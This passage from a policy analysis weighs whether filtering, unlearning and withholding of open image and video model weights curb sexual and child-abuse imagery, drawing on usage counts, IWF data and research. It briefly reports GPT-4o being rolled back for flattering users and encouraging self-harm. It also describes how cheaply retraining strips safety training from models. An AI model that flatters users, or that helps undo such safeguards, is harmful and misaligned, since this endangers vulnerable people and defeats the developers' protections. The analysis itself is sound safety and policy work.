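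But 2.x also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual models than 1.x. If the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models had been the same on both versions, 2.x would have had about 460 sexual models instead of 186. The filter therefore reduced the number of sexual models by about 60 percent if 2.x was unpopular for other reasons, and by more than 99 percent if the filter also caused that unpopularity. Users did have other reasons to avoid 2.x, because they also found it poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists.

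Neither percentage shows that the total number of sexual images fell. Anyone who wanted to make them could keep using 1.x and later move to SDXL. Calculating a displacement ratio requires knowing how many sexual images people would have made with an unfiltered 2.x, and how many extra ones they made with other versions because 2.x was filtered. Nobody has measured either number. Civitai opened the same month 2.0 came out, so its records have no "before" period, and Kamachee and colleagues counted what was on the site at one point in time, not what users added each month.

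Filtering may still have had a benefit that these counts don't measure. For eight months, Stability AI released no base model that was better for making sexual images than the old one, though people could improve the old one with adapters.

The near-total neglect of 2.x also doesn't prove that its filter was strong. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 2.x models still produced sexually explicit images. Few people had a reason to work around the filter when 1.x was free and already did what they wanted. A weak filter can drive users to an equally good substitute, but it might not stop them if there were none.

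### How easily a filter can be undone

Creţu and colleagues tested a different filter, which removes images of children from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend this for models that also learn from adult pornography, because a model can combine two ideas that it has only seen separately. The best of more than 20 automated detection methods caught 94 percent of the images of children. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6 percent it missed would amount to millions.

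The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered data. They could not ethically or legally test for abuse material, so they tried to generate a child wearing glasses. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With the filtered models, a user needed 12 attempts on one dataset and nine on the other for a 95 percent chance of success, so each attempt worked roughly a quarter of the time. Further training on pictures of children brought the filtered models to within one attempt of the unfiltered ones, although the children in their pictures still looked older. The filter made no significant difference once somebody had adapted the model to depict a particular child.

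To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues used a cartoon creature invented after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the training data contained no images of it. Prompts alone never produced the creature. After further training on 200 pictures of it, the model drew the creature wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The researchers conclude that filtering gives closed models limited protection and open models none.

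Filtering offers no protection against someone willing to retrain the model. For someone who isn't, the result for prompts alone suggests that a perfect filter would work, at least until somebody shared an adapter. The test used a child wearing glasses, which may be an easier combination to generate than the material the filter is meant to prevent. If so, the test understates the protection.

### Video models and the rise in abuse videos

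Wan, Alibaba's family of open video models, complicates the case for filtering training data. Alibaba reports that it scored all of Wan 2.1's training data for sexual content and filtered it by score, but gives no details. Wan still became one of the main tools for making sexual videos.

Kamachee and colleagues identified ten open video model families that each had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They compared how often each family appeared in sexual and non-sexual material on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and in an archive of Civitai's models. Each cell below gives a family's share of the sexual results, then its share of the non-sexual results.

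| Model family | Reddit searches | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4% | 0.7% / 14% | No data |

Sexual use is concentrated in a few model families. Two families account for 86 percent of the sexual results on Reddit, and Wan alone accounts for 94 percent of the sexual videos on Civitai. A few developers could therefore affect most of this activity, at least until users moved to other models.

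These figures are weaker evidence that missing safeguards determine which model people choose. Wan also generated 91 percent of the non-sexual videos on Civitai, so it was popular for everything. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet people rarely used the model for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Wan's filter was weak, which may be true. But people who wanted sexual videos may instead have made adapters for Wan because no unfiltered model was as good, whereas in 2022 they could stay with Stable Diffusion 1.x. The data cover sexual content in general, including some cartoons, so Kamachee and colleagues have to assume that abusive use follows the same pattern.

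The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation legally permitted to search for and assess child sexual abuse material, publishes the best-known count of AI-generated abuse videos. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 13 in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In January, IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) put the increase at 26,362 percent, based on a slightly lower count. The percentage is large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, analysts assessed 63,682 criminal videos in 2025, so about 5 percent were AI-generated.

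IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* links the rise partly to the open video models released in 2025. It also warns that the count depends on where analysts search and what the public reports, and that offenders may have switched from still images to video. The totals are consistent with such a switch. IWF assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025, 8,029 of them in 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all stills. In 2025, stills fell to roughly 4,500, and the combined total rose by only 15 percent.

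The switch doesn't seem to have lasted. IWF found 6,310 AI-generated stills in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Either many people had gone back to making stills, or new people were making them, or IWF was finding more of what existed. These counts are probably all too low, because analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows that it is.

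A switch from still images to video could increase harm even if the number of items stayed the same. The IWF placed 65 percent of the AI videos in its most severe legal category, compared with about a third of the AI images.

### Resistance to modification in 2026

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training ("unlearning") and make it hard to restore. Researchers measure that difficulty in steps of further training, each of which is one small adjustment to the weights.

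By that measure, resistance was still weak in 2026. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that attackers consistently undo standard safety training and unlearning within dozens of training steps. Researchers often report that the stronger methods they design withstand thousands of training examples, but even the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes cases in which training a language model on ten unrelated examples restored knowledge it had supposedly lost, which means the unlearning had only hidden that knowledge.

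Unlearning in image models sometimes fails even when no one is trying to defeat it. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested standard unlearning methods with ordinary prompts, and nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images still contained what the model was supposed to have forgotten. An image model starts each picture from random noise, and the methods worked for some starting points but not others.

The most encouraging method for sexual imagery, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. But Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack cost $50 and the attacker shared the result as an adapter that was downloaded 433 times, the average for a celebrity adapter on Civitai, the cost would be about 12 cents per download.

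Nudity may also be unusually hard to remove from a model permanently. Filtering an entire field of science out of a language model's training data seems to leave a lasting gap, but filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. An image model that can already draw people in any pose probably needs little extra training to draw them naked.

Still, most people who modify models aren't attacking their safeguards. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face with three kinds of attack and found that many modified models had kept a fair degree of safety. A smaller group was high-risk, including some models not advertised as sexual. Someone who picks a model at random may therefore get one with a working safeguard, but someone looking for sexual images will presumably choose a high-risk one.

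Developers have published little evidence on whether these safeguards work outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release. None of the ten video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied mentioned such a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the safeguards' real-world effectiveness as a gap in the evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers build them in but calls them early-stage.

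### Delay and withholding

If a developer keeps its weights private, users still have the open models that are already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open models are about a year behind the best closed ones, and Casper and colleagues put the gap at six to 12 months. Both estimates concern general ability, so the gap for images or video may differ. The delay also ends once a rival publishes an equivalent model, so if one developer waits six months but a rival publishes after two, users wait only two months.

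Withholding weights is more useful when the developer uses the time to look for misuse. The developer can first offer the model through its own servers, see what people try to do with it, and add safeguards before publishing the weights. Stability AI ran a beta test before releasing Stable Diffusion but reportedly didn't check for non-consensual nudes.

Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's server, which would let the developer cut off access. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and image generators work in many rounds, each requiring an exchange with the server. Splitting might work for a trial period, but a model split this way isn't openly released.

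Developers can withhold an open-weight model only before they release it. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, which it hosts, after outsiders found that the model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Removing an open model from hubs mainly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet, as with the adapters removed from Civitai.

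### Is the cat out of the bag?

The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument against these restrictions can be set out as four premises.

1. Capable models without safeguards are already public, and nobody can recall them.
2. People who want abusive images can obtain and use those models.
3. The existing models are good enough that a new one would add little.
4. If one developer adds safeguards, another will release an equivalent model without them.

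If all four were true, safeguards on the next model would prevent almost nothing.

The first premise is true. A developer can't fix models already built on a mistake, even after correcting the mistake itself. LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the early Stable Diffusion models, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023. Its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original.

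Kamachee and colleagues answer the second premise with their point about unskilled teenagers, and the many unanswered requests on the 4chan board support that point. But a teenager who uses a nudify site doesn't need skill. A safeguard in the next model would have to stop the site's operator, who has the skill and a financial reason to remove it. The reply therefore applies better to people who would run a model themselves, or need a volunteer to do it for them, than to customers of nudify sites.

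The third premise holds better for still images than for video. Kamachee and colleagues expect early choices by large developers to have lasting effects, but this also means that old models stay in use. Stable Diffusion and SDXL, then about three years old, were still widely used on the 4chan board in early 2026, so they were evidently good enough for many users. Older video tools produced short, jerky clips, and IWF saw convincing ones become common only after better open models came out. IWF reports that videos with several people are still less convincing, so open models still lack some abilities or have them only in part.

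The likelihood of the fourth premise depends on how many developers could release a substitute. If n developers decide independently, and each has probability p of releasing an unsafeguarded model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five developers, that chance is 97 percent if p = 0.5 and 41 percent if p = 0.1. The decisions aren't actually independent, because developers copy one another and are subject to some of the same laws. The piracy blocks likewise worked better when they covered many sites at once.

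Stability AI's apparent reversal after Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that a developer acting alone may not keep its own safeguards. The argument that restrictions come too late is largely correct for still images, because adequate free models are already widely available. It is wrong for abilities that no open model yet has, provided that most leading developers jointly keep those abilities out of open models.

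### Marginal risk and closed models

A more careful version of the argument looks at marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could do anyway. Suppose people would make N abusive items with an unrestricted new model, each causing harm h. If the developer restricts it, they make a fraction d of those items with an older tool instead, each causing harm k. The restriction prevents:

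N × h − d × N × k

If every item moves to the older tool (d = 1) and does as much harm as an item from the new model would have done (k = h), the restriction prevents nothing. In an invented example where 90 percent of the items move and each does 80 percent as much harm, the restriction prevents 28 percent of the harm. The same calculation weakens the case for restricting a model that is no better than those already available.

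*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because customers can also retrain some closed models through the developer's service. It cites an experiment in which retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, compromised its safety training. The same attack worked on Llama 2, an open model. This is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but the argument overlooks that a company hosting the retraining can inspect the examples, close the account and delete the altered model. The developer can do none of this when someone retrains an open model on their own computer.

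Grok shows even more clearly that a closed model is not necessarily safe. xAI kept control of the model and deliberately allowed sexual videos months before people used Grok to undress large numbers of women in images on X. Grok's video generator already accounted for 12.7 percent of the sexual results when Kamachee and colleagues added it to their Reddit searches in 2025. xAI could stop the abuse because the weights were closed, but it acted only after a public outcry, and its response was incomplete.

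Some offenders wouldn't switch to a closed model even if it allowed what they wanted. IWF has seen dark-web forums advise against hosted generators, or ban members who use them for abuse material, because the activity could be traced. If developers withheld better open models, these offenders would probably stay with older open models. The restriction would then limit the realism of their material more than the amount.

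### What restrictions cost

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its maker's permission. Casper and colleagues mention the safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Creţu and colleagues needed an open version of Stable Diffusion to show that even a perfect filter can fail. If developers withheld weights, the public would know less about whether safeguards work.

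Filters also remove capabilities that nobody meant to ban. After Creţu and colleagues filtered images of children out of the training data, their models were worse at generating playgrounds, and prompts for "woman" or "mother" were less likely to produce young women. A model trained without images of people would presumably be safe from this kind of misuse, but few artists would want it. Adults who make consensual erotic images need almost the same capabilities as people who make abusive ones, so an effective filter will affect both. Kamachee and colleagues add that American courts may protect consensual nudification as free speech.

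Some restrictions would hurt competition more than others. One method for filtering text added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, although it also threw out many harmless documents. Staged release requires servers, staff and months of waiting, which a large company can manage more easily than a university or a small firm. Requiring everyone to use staged release could leave the market to companies that never publish weights. Kamachee and colleagues accept that powerful open models are probably inevitable and argue for safeguards instead of a prohibition.

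### How the law treats open-weight developers

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from its prohibitions, so the EU's ban on nudification applies to open systems too. However, the Act treats a model as a component of a system, so a developer that publishes only weights could argue that the ban applies to whoever builds an app with them. It's also unclear what counts as the "significant technical modification" that takes a result outside the ban. Retraining a filtered model would probably qualify, but loading somebody else's adapter is a less clear case.

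If the EU holds publishers of weights responsible, the effect could extend far beyond Europe. A hosted service can block users in Europe and keep operating elsewhere, but downloaded weights work anywhere, so a developer might find it simpler to publish one filtered version for everyone.

Britain has concentrated on models made or adapted for abuse, and it is now an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, developing a model for hyper-realistic material of this kind carries up to five years in prison. The law is much easier to apply to someone who trains an abusive adapter than to the developer of a general-purpose model. The government has also planned to let bodies such as IWF test whether models can produce such material,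 since this testing would otherwise be illegal, but IWF notes that companies have no legal duty to test before release.

In early 2026, IWF found no American federal law that explicitly bans such generators, although producing the images can be a crime. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't affect someone who only publishes a model, but state law can. The Arkansas law on image generators applies if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards", and a court would have to decide whether a filter that others can undo for tens of dollars is reasonable.

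In early 2026, the EU was still negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, adapt or share models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In October, the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

### Predictions and how to refute them

The evidence supports different predictions depending on what substitutes exist and who else joins the restriction.

| Situation | Prediction | What would refute it |
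|---|---|---|
| One developer filters a new model while a similar unfiltered one stays available | Few people use the new model for sexual images, but the total hardly changes | Monthly uploads of sexual images, across all models, fall below their counterfactual and stay there |
| All the leading open developers filter or withhold an ability that no open model has | Abusive material that needs this ability stays rare until an open equivalent appears | It spreads as fast as AI video did in 2025, although no open equivalent exists |
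| A popular model resists modification, but hubs accept altered versions | Sexual use starts late, then catches up within months | A year later, sexual versions are still rare relative to other versions |
| A popular model resists modification, and the main hubs reject altered versions | Casual use falls, while skilled makers and nudify operators adapt | Casual users take up altered versions as quickly as they did for unprotected models |
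| Hubs remove a base model that has been public for months | New downloads fall, but nudify sites and existing users carry on | Leading nudify sites close or switch to noticeably worse models |

The first prediction has the most support, because it closely matches what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.x. The second matters most for policy but has the least support, because the leading open developers have never jointly withheld a capability. The rapid rise in AI-generated abuse videos after better open models appeared is consistent with the second prediction, but the IWF's own searches may explain part of that rise.

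Researchers testing the third and fourth predictions should compare the number of sexual versions of a model with the number of its other versions, because a raw count would make an unpopular model look safe. For the fifth, they could submit the same harmless test picture to nudify sites before and after the removal, and use a detector to identify the model behind each result.
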